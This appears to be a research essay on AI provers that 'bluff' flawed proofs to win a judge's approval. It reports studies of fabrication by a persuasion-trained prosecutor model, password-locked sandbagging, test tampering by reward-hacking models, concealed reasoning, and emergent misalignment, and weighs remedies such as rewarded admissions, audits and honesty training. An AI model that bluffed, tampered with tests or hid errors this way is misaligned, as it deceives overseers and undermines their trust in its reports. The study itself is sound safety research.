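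A prover that can check its own work submits the 40 proofs and admits failure on the other 60 attempts. With *a* = 0.6, it earns 0.36 from the proofs and 0.36 from the admissions. The total of 0.72 is more than the 0.6 it would get for giving up at once, so it keeps trying. It stops bluffing without losing any proofs.

Even this prover can stop attempting hard problems if training penalizes effort. Trying first and admitting failure only if the attempt fails earns, on average, *p*(*t* − *a*) more than giving up immediately. For a problem it solves one time in ten, the gain is 0.05 when *a* is 0.4, but only 0.01 when *a* is 0.8. If training also deducted 0.03 for a long attempt, the prover would still try at the lower reward but not at the higher one.

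The reward for admission therefore works best against unchecked and concealed bluffs. Against blind bluffs, it can only make the prover give up on whole problems. The reward also has to lie between *q* and *t*, which is sometimes impossible. In the earlier worked example, the judge accepted persuasive bluffs more often than correct proofs, so an admission that earned more than such a bluff would also earn more than a correct proof.

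### Premises presented as common knowledge

The text of a bluff sometimes seems to reveal what the model was doing. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* divides the failures of AI systems on First Proof into four kinds. A model may invent a citation or a lemma, smuggle in a premise (assert something the proof depends on without proving or citing it), solve an easier problem without saying so, or get each step right on its own without checking that the steps fit together.

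The paper then examines eight proofs that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for three of the First Proof questions. All eight contained a smuggled premise, and none had a confirmed fake citation. One question is whether two probability measures from quantum field theory are equivalent, and they are not. In one proof, Gemini assumed that a measure in the question was equivalent to a much simpler one and called this "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". The assumption is false in three dimensions, the case in the question, but the rest of the argument follows from it.

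Eight proofs are far too few to show how common smuggling is. First Proof had also already reported invented citations or smuggled premises on these questions. The model was weaker than the ones First Proof tested, and the count comes from the paper's own manual audit. Stronger models did invent sources on one of the same questions.

A model may call a false claim "fundamental" because the word fits the style of a proof, not to conceal a problem. Mathematicians often use such phrases for claims that really are standard. Four of the eight proofs had no such phrase in the places that mattered. In one of them, the model applied a real theorem in a setting that the theorem doesn't cover. An automatic search for words like "clearly" and "well-known", followed by a check with a model judge, missed all four. These four could easily be blind bluffs, because nothing in the text suggests that the model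 detected a problem.

*QED* (2026), which describes a system of several cooperating models and is unrelated to QED-Nano, offers better evidence that models know they are bluffing in some cases. It reports that models often recognise what they need to prove and then pass over it with "it is straightforward to verify", while proving routine lemmas in great detail. But a model can recognise that a claim needs a proof without recognising that it doesn't have one, just as a student might write the same phrase because they sincerely think the step is easy.

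### Asking the model to grade its own proof

A more direct test is to show the model its own proof in a fresh context and ask whether it is correct. Dekoninck and colleagues did this with four models. Three of them judged their own proofs less accurately than they judged any other model's, with o3 right about only 76.9% of its own. We would expect this if many bluffs are blind, since a model is likely to miss its own errors when it reads the proof. But the figures count both missed flaws and wrong rejections of correct proofs, so they don't measure the share of bluffs that are blind.

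The results differ when a model is asked about one step at a time. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, had models write proofs for 300 problems in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". Each step states that a formula follows from at most five earlier ones, and a program checks whether it does. They then took individual steps out of each model's proofs and asked that model whether each one was valid.

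The models often rejected steps that they had used themselves. This happened in about 20% of GPT-5.2's proofs and 54% of GPT-5's. If we count only the incorrect proofs, the share was about 41% for GPT-5.2 and 73% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. (These percentages undo a logarithmic scaling in the published index, assuming its default setting. Arkoudas and Batzoglou put the first figure at nearly 40%, but that reads the index as a plain probability.)

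On these problems, a large share of the flawed proofs weren't blind bluffs. Arkoudas and Batzoglou think the models can make the right local judgements but fail to use that ability during a longer task. This is the unchecked explanation. Their results also fit concealment, since a model that hid a bad step in a proof might still reject that step when asked about it alone. But a program checked these proofs, so a model had little to gain from hiding an error.

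Jenne and colleagues' review is a rougher version of the same test on real mathematics. Each proof or counterexample was checked by a fresh copy of the model that had written it. The copies accepted 84% and rejected the other 20 or so. If those rejections were right, the model could find flaws in its work that it hadn't reported.

Asking a model about a single step of its proof can make a bluff look easier to catch than it was, because this removes the surrounding argument and directs attention to the right place. If asked about the whole proof instead, the model may miss a flaw that it would recognise immediately if someone pointed to it, so the bluff can look too hard to catch. In either case, researchers also have to count how often the model rejects its own correct work.

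### Stated confidence

If a model gives a wrong proof a 95% chance of being right, that looks like either a blind bluff or a concealed one. But models' stated confidence is unreliable, so the figure may not mean much.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. After they removed those that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model's average forecast was 61.7%, but it solved 9, or 10.3%. A forecast of 50% for every conjecture would have scored better on squared error, the usual measure.

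The forecasts were still somewhat informative. A solved problem had a higher forecast than an unsolved one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems with forecasts of at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70.

This overconfidence didn't lead to many false claims. For 75 of the original 100 conjectures, the final record lists only partial progress and no claimed solution, partly because a separate copy of the model had to approve every claim. The overconfidence was also in forecasts made before the work began. A model can be too optimistic about a problem and still judge accurately whether its finished proof works, so the forecasts are weak evidence about bluffing.

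Arkoudas and Batzoglou had models fill gaps in chains of equations and recorded how confident the models were in their finished work. They found widespread miscalibration, mostly overconfidence, and concluded that accepting answers above some confidence level would be unreliable. A model can also be overconfident when it admits failure. If it insists that a gap can't be filled when it can, it sounds candid but is as wrong as a model that falsely claims to have filled it.

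The confidence a model expresses may also differ from its internal confidence, which researchers can estimate, for instance, from how consistently it gives the same answer. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that, on two of its measures, mismatched wording more often understated the model's internal confidence than overstated it. A mismatch is therefore weak evidence of concealment, since a model concealing a bluff should overstate its confidence.

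### Lie detection and honesty training

*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes lie detection (identifying which of a model's statements it believes to be false) from honesty training (getting the model to make fewer such statements). The two can support each other, because a more honest version of a model could identify the original's lies.

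Their definition of a lie is wider than the one used here. It doesn't require an intention to deceive, and it includes statements that the model would recognise as false in most other contexts, even if it was "confused" when it made them. Unchecked and concealed bluffs would therefore both count as lies, and we couldn't tell from a high rate of lying which kind a prover was producing.

The team at Anthropic tested both goals in five settings where Claude models give false answers. Three of the settings used models that the researchers had trained to lie or withhold what they knew. None of the techniques could use labelled examples from these settings, since in practice nobody would have them. The models were initially honest 27% of the time on average. Training them on honest replies to prompts that encouraged deception raised this to 52%, and adding an instruction to be honest raised it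 to 65%.

Lie detection improved less. The simplest method was to quote a model's statements back to it and ask whether they were false. On average, this ranked a lie above an honest statement 82% of the time, and the best method did so 88% of the time. In the three settings where the team could compare detection with and without the model's reasoning trace, including the trace raised the score by only about two percentage points on average.

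Concealed bluffs are hard to identify from reasoning traces. The clearest evidence we could expect to find is a model writing in its trace that a lemma is unproved, then calling it obvious in the final proof. Even then, the model might have settled its doubt without writing down how. If the trace never mentions the gap, that is weaker evidence against concealment, because models needn't write down everything that affects their output.

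The setting closest to proof writing used competition mathematics. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, in which case it imitated a stronger one. If the model could usually solve a problem with the password, they counted its wrong answers without the password as lies. They admit that this classification is doubtful, since the model may believe its wrong answers or have no settled belief about them.

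To look for such beliefs, they had the model continue the conversation as the user. It labeled 77% of its wrong solutions as wrong, but also 40% of its correct ones. If one in five of a prover's solutions were wrong and it labeled them at those rates, only about a third of the solutions it labeled wrong would actually be wrong.

Nobody in this experiment trained a model to win a judge's approval for its proofs, so the results don't show whether provers conceal gaps. But the method could help researchers find out. If a prover were given honesty training that contained no mathematics, it might then report gaps it had previously passed over. The training couldn't have taught it to see those gaps, so it must have been able to see them when it bluffed.

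To tell whether the prover hid gaps or just hadn't checked for them, the researchers would need to ask the original prover, in neutral terms, to look for errors. If it found 60% of the gaps, and also reported 60% after honesty training, there would be no need to suppose that it had hidden any. If it found 30% when asked neutrally but reported 60% after honesty training, with no more false confessions, concealment would be more plausible. It still wouldn't be certain, because honesty training might also have made the model check more carefully.

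A prover that reported no extra gaps could still be hiding some, because a model can withhold information even after honesty training. In one of the five settings, researchers had trained the model to pursue a hidden goal and deny it, and honesty training raised its honesty rate to only 36%.

Developers might also want to reward a prover for passing a lie detector. Wang and colleagues didn't test this and are unsure whether it would work. They trained their models to lie but not to defend those lies when asked about them in another context, which may be why simply asking worked so well. A detector used as a reward would be another fallible judge, and training against it could teach a prover to approve its own bluffs in a fresh context.

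## Which findings about proofs carry over to other domains

Findings about proof bluffing could apply to other domains in two ways. Training on a judge's approval might produce persuasive errors in programs or policy advice for the same reasons that it can in proofs. Or a model that learned to bluff in proofs might also bluff in other tasks. Either could be true without the other. A company that never trains on proofs only has to worry about the first, while one that trains a general assistant partly on proofs has to worry about both.

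### How other work differs from a proof

The theory of optimising for a verdict doesn't depend on the outputs being proofs, and Wen and colleagues saw the effect with programs and with answers to questions about a text. But the size of the effect, and the chance that anyone notices it, depend on the kind of work. The table gives rough judgements for five kinds of work.

| Output | Is truth well defined? | Does an exact check exist? | Can one step contain the error? | Do outside facts matter? | Does the judge have interests or feelings to appeal to? |
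|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal proof | Mostly | Yes, after faithful translation into Lean | Usually | Hardly | Hardly |
| Code | Yes, if the specification is clear | For some programs | Often | Sometimes | Hardly |
| Summary of a long text | For accuracy, but less so for emphasis | No, though the judge can consult the text | False statements yes, omissions no | Only those in the text | Sometimes |
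| Policy advice | Partly, since it also depends on values | No | Seldom | Yes | Yes |
| Argument that an AI system is safe | Mostly, but the answer may come too late | No | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |

Code is the domain closest to proofs. The main difference is that most programs have no complete specification, so developers rely on tests, which cover only the cases somebody thought of.

Summaries allow bluffing by omission, which proofs mostly prevent. If a report describes four benefits of a drug and one serious side effect, a summary that lists only the benefits contains no false sentence, so a judge who checks it line by line finds nothing wrong. In a proof, an omission leaves a gap at a particular place, because some later line doesn't follow from the earlier ones. If every line is true and follows from those before it, the conclusion must be true. Policy advice has no such guarantee, because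 an adviser can select true facts that support a bad policy.

The judge of a safety argument may also want a particular answer, whereas a proof judge usually gains nothing if a lemma is true. Reviewers might work for the company that hopes to release the system, and a model could learn that they are lenient about arguments for releasing it.

### A prosecutor trained to convince a juror

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) provides recent evidence that the mechanism works outside mathematics. It uses a courtroom game based on records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A small model, Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B, played the prosecutor, and a larger model played a juror. The prosecutor received a list of evidence and had three turns to persuade the juror to convict. After each turn, the juror gave its probability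 of conviction. The prosecutor's reward was the total rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. The team trained the prosecutor for 100 steps on 1,121 cases and tested it on another 100 cases.

The evidence list makes this game unusually similar to a proof. A factual claim counts as fabricated if nothing on the list supports it, much as a step in a proof needs support from earlier steps or known results. In an open-ended debate, fabrication is hard to identify. In an 1804 murder case, for example, the evidence described weeks of rumours about a ghost in Hammersmith, and the prosecutor fabricated the claim that nobody had reported seeing a ghost on the night of the killing.

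When the juror started at a 10% probability of conviction, Qwen3-4B raised it by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 points afterwards. Qwen3-8B raised it by 37 points before training and 86 afterwards. Over the same training, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. Wei and colleagues also looked for 11 kinds of misconduct, including misrepresenting real evidence and pressing the juror to change its mind. The average number of kinds per game rose by more than a quarter.

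The smaller prosecutor fabricated more when the juror was harder to persuade. By the end of training, it made up evidence in 73% of games against a juror who began at 50%, and in nearly all games against one who began at 10%. This fits the theory that bluffing is most rewarding where honest work is least likely to succeed, although a comparison of only two jurors is weak evidence.

To see which tactics the reward favoured, the team analysed 8,800 games, adjusting for the strength of each case and for the model and prompt. Misrepresentation, coercion and fabrication were among the tactics most strongly associated with a higher final probability of conviction. Some legitimate tactics, such as appeals to logic, were also positively associated with it. The prosecutor could therefore improve without becoming dishonest, but nothing in the reward favoured honest tactics. These are correlations,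 so they don't establish how much any one tactic influenced the juror.

The prosecutor in this game always argued for conviction, so its reward did not depend on whether the defendant was guilty. In proof training, the judge normally accepts correct proofs more often than flawed ones, which gives the prover some incentive to be correct. The prosecutor is closer to the sneaky prover in a prover-verifier game, so we should expect more fabrication from the prosecutor than from a prover whose judge at least sometimes rewards truth.

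### Whether the prosecutor knew, and what reduced the fabrication

Wei and colleagues also tested whether the prosecutor could recognise its own fabrications. They took 100 fabricated claims from each of three stages of training and asked the model whether each claim was a true fact about the case. They asked once outside the game and once during it, where the model had to answer as the prosecutor.

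Claims from later in training were easier to recognise as false, so the fabrications became more blatant. But for any fixed set of claims, later versions of the model were worse at recognising them as false. In the terms used for proofs, training for approval seems to have made more of the bluffs blind. A prover that can spot its own errors at the start of training might lose that ability by the end.

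The models also made more mistakes when they answered as the prosecutor. Wei and colleagues interpret this as hallucination under pressure, but the test can't distinguish that from a prosecutor knowingly defending a false claim in court.

The team then tried three kinds of remedy. One was to tell the prosecutor which tactics were acceptable, in some versions after training it on 614 games without misconduct. This reduced misconduct at first, but most of the benefit disappeared once the team resumed training the prosecutor to win the juror's approval. Sometimes the prosecutor identified a tactic as forbidden in its reasoning trace but still used it in its speech.

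Another attempted remedy was to teach the model to detect fabrications. It became almost perfect at this, but its rate of misconduct barely changed. This suggests that a prover's ability to find its own errors may do little to reduce bluffing unless the reward encourages it to use that ability.

Penalties worked better when the team subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each kind of misconduct an auditor found, enough to cancel a gain of 30 percentage points in the juror's probability. After 200 steps, misconduct had fallen by 56.7% for Qwen3-4B and 55.3% for Qwen3-8B. The models' persuasive effect rose by only 27.3% and 26.0%, compared with about 76% and 132% in the original training. When this training started from honest examples by a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, misconduct fell by 72.1% and 60.5%, and persuasive effect rose by 31.0% and 48.5%.

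These reductions probably overstate the improvement. The model that played the juror also audited the games, and its audits determined both the penalties and the final count of misconduct. Some of the fall could come from misconduct that the auditor no longer detected. The penalties mainly removed coercive tactics, which tend to be visible in the wording, and did less to reduce factual distortions, which have to be checked against the evidence. An experiment with proofs could test this by penalising the bluffs that one model finds and using Lean to count those that remain.

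### Emotional appeals and exact checks

Proofs may make oversight look easier than it is in domains such as policy advice, where there is more room for emotional appeals and Lean cannot check the answer.

The point about emotion is weaker than it first seems. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI systems moved people further than every group of humans did, beating ordinary participants by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite competitive debaters by 4.6.

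The AI systems' advantage over human debaters seems to come from the amount of information they provide. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half, while the AI systems wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of fact-checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. People's ratings of the arguments and of how much they had learned fell roughly twice as much as their ratings of how enjoyable or understanding the AI was.

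An AI system can be very persuasive by making many plausible statements, much as a prover does. Emotion may matter more when the aim is to get people to act. In the fourth experiment, the AI's effect on donations to a charity was more than three times that of professional canvassers, and people rated the AI higher on both emotional appeal and information.

The study does support the objection in another way. Across the first two experiments, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to people's sense that the persuader had made things up. If true and false claims are about equally persuasive, the gap between their acceptance rates is close to zero, and training on approval barely favors true claims over false ones. In Grayzel's test, Gemma judging alone had a gap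 of 67.5 percentage points on olympiad proofs. The tests aren't comparable, but they suggest that results on proofs can understate the danger in other domains even when nobody appeals to emotion.

However, nobody trained the AI systems on these people's reactions, and the conversations were short. A professional reviewer with time to look things up should do better. The effect also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later. This fading wouldn't help a developer much, because training would normally use the verdict people gave on the day of the conversation.

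Lean's exact check of proofs doesn't make measured bluffing rates too low if the experimenter withholds Lean from the judge, as in a sandwiching experiment. A remedy that relies on Lean wouldn't carry over to policy advice, which has no equivalent check, but a penalty based on expert audits might.

### When the world gives feedback

Studying proofs could also make oversight look harder than it is in other domains. A bad proof of an obscure lemma may never cause a visible problem, but a bad program crashes and a bad sales forecast turns out to be wrong. If events regularly expose false claims, training on real work would reward a model less for persuading its judge.

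The theory's worked example gives an idea of how much feedback is needed. In it, the judge accepted 90% of correct proofs, 95% of persuasive bluffs and 5% of ordinary flawed proofs. Suppose outside events expose one in ten persuasive bluffs before the model receives its reward, and never discredit a correct proof. The bluffs' effective acceptance rate then falls to 85.5%, below the rate for correct proofs, which is enough to prevent the long-run harm on problems the model can solve.

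When a model can't solve a problem, exposing one in ten of its persuasive bluffs does almost nothing to discourage bluffing, because the alternative is an ordinary flawed proof that the judge accepts only 5% of the time. Real-world events would have to expose about 95% of the persuasive bluffs to remove their advantage, or 58% if the developer also gave a reward of 0.4 for admitting failure. Real-world feedback therefore helps least with tasks beyond the model's ability, unless admitting failure is also rewarded.

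The feedback also has to be hard to manipulate. Running a program's tests gives feedback from the world, but a model can tamper with the tests. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) describes a model in OpenAI's o3-mini family that learned to do this. Its grader didn't catch the tampering, and by the end of training the model cheated about 80% of the time.

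Feedback can also come too late. A city may have to wait ten years to learn whether a housing policy worked, and even then it can't see what would have happened without the policy. For an argument that an AI system is safe, the most informative feedback could be the accident the argument was supposed to rule out. The objection is therefore persuasive for routine programming and short-term forecasts, but much less so for the decisions where people most want oversight to work.

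### Which protocols need an argument in pieces

Some of the protocols for weak judges only work if an argument can be divided into suitable parts. Debate by repeated halving, for example, requires that a false conclusion always involves at least one false lemma. Many proofs can be written this way, but a recommendation to build a dam often can't, because all 20 claims in its favour may be true and the recommendation may still be wrong if it gives too little weight to the villages the dam would flood. An opponent in an ordinary debate could bring up the villages, and this might help the judge a lot, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee that it would.

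Doubly-efficient debate and prover-estimator debate have the same limit, because both also need an argument that divides into parts.

A prover-verifier game doesn't need such an argument, because the judge scores the solution as a whole. The correction that uses audits doesn't need one either, because the auditor only decides whether a whole output is correct. Both need reliable labels, so they should carry over fairly well to code with a clear specification. Policy advice is harder because experts may disagree about which recommendations are right, so the auditor's labels would partly record the auditor's values.

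### Teaching a model wrong mathematics

Further training on a narrow task can make a model behave harmfully on unrelated ones, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that Betley and colleagues discovered the effect by training GPT-4o on insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including suggestions of violence as a way to make quick money.

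Training a model on wrong mathematics can also make it misaligned on unrelated questions. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including mathematics, and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They trained separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers, then asked them 44 unrelated questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. The copies trained on correct answers didn't become misaligned. All the sets of wrong answers caused a similar degree of misalignment, more than insecure code did, and subtly wrong answers had slightly more effect than obviously wrong ones.

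The result was very different when the team trained GPT-4o on 5,039 poor human-written answers to maths questions. Less than 1% of the model's responses were misaligned once the team excluded versions that had become incoherent.

Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters from its original training text. A character who gives bad advice on purpose fits the synthetic wrong answers well, so training on them strengthens that character and the rest of its behaviour. They found a feature in GPT-4o that was most active on quotations from morally questionable people. Strengthening this feature made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. The feature was not very active in models trained on human-written mistakes.

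*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found a similar contrast. Training on human-written web documents about villains and domination didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, but training on synthetic questions and answers based on the same documents did. The two kinds of text also differed in format, so it isn't clear that human authorship made the difference.

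A blind proof bluff is like an honest student's error, and these results suggest it wouldn't spread far into other domains. A concealed bluff is closer to deliberately wrong advice, so it might. Knowing which kind a prover produces would therefore help a developer predict what else the prover has learned. This is an inference, because these experiments didn't reward the model for persuading a judge that its mathematics was right.

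The share of bad examples matters too. In the OpenAI experiments, misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health answers were wrong, but in the coding data it appeared only when three quarters of the examples were insecure. The feature associated with questionable characters became more active when only 5% of the examples in either field were bad, before the misalignment tests detected anything. Even under the strictest rule in Grayzel's test, about one in seven accepted proofs had been failed by experts. Rewarding such proofs differs from training on bad health advice, but their share isn't obviously too small to matter.

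Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that models can learn to misbehave only on the training task, but that misbehaving generally is a more stable and efficient solution. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. Models usually mastered the task before becoming misaligned, so stopping training early prevented this in most cases while keeping over 90% of the improvement or performance on the task.

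### From reward hacking to other misconduct

Reward hacking is a closer comparison to proof bluffing than wrong answers are, because the model finds the trick itself and the grader rewards it. Wang and colleagues compared two copies of o3-mini trained on the same programming problems. One had learned to tamper with tests, and the other had trained under a stricter grader. Neither gave any misaligned answers on the 44 questions. But the model that tampered with tests more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools it didn't have, and was more willing to remove safety checks that got in the way of its task.

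When a model answers as though it had used a missing tool, it is doing something very similar to presenting a proof it doesn't have. So the best evidence here points to a fairly specific kind of spread, where a model that learns in one area to get credit for work it hasn't done also does so in another. The 44 questions would have missed this because they test for malice and lawbreaking.

Anthropic found a larger effect. According to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), MacDiarmid and colleagues showed in 2025 that models that learned reward hacking in Anthropic's own training environments then misbehaved on unrelated tests. Golechha and his colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this on four open models, using programming tasks with three known loopholes.

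In one version, the prompt described the loopholes and asked the model not to use them. All four models learned to use them in most settings. In the runs with the most extreme misbehaviour, the overall misalignment score was only 4.0% to 6.4%. In another version, the models first trained on about 70,000 invented documents that described the loopholes. The two Olmo models then learned to cheat, with misalignment scores of 5.7% to 12.8%. The two GPT-OSS models didn't learn to cheat.

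Much of the increase came from a single test, Frame Colleague. The smaller Olmo model failed it 65% of the time in one run and 39% in another, and the larger one failed it 25% and 15% of the time. Even the 12.8% score is hard to attribute to reward hacking, because a comparison model that had no loopholes to exploit also became more misaligned. The invented documents alone had raised two models' scores before any training on rewards. Golechha and colleagues conclude that reward hacking appeared consistently but did not consistently come with wider misalignment.

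A stronger KL penalty also sometimes changed the reasoning traces. The model would try to solve the problem properly in its trace, then cheat in its answer without mentioning the cheating. If provers did the same, a developer could read a sincere attempt at a proof in the trace and still receive a bluffed proof.

None of the experiments described here trained a model to bluff a proof judge and then tested its honesty on other tasks. Researchers could do this by adapting the OpenAI comparison. They would train two copies of a prover on the same problems, one with a judge that reliably accepts a certain kind of bluff and the other with a judge that catches it. They would then give both copies tasks unrelated to mathematics and count how often each falsely claims to have finished or invents a source.

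Measuring each behaviour separately would be better than using one overall score. Domingues and colleagues measured eight behaviours, including deception, hallucination and sycophancy, in eight models after training on 13 datasets. Models with almost the same overall misalignment rate could differ greatly in which behaviours had increased. If the bluffing prover hallucinated more but didn't deceive more, its training might have weakened its ability to check itself. If it deceived more on tasks where it demonstrably knew the answer, that would be much better evidence that it had learned to conceal.
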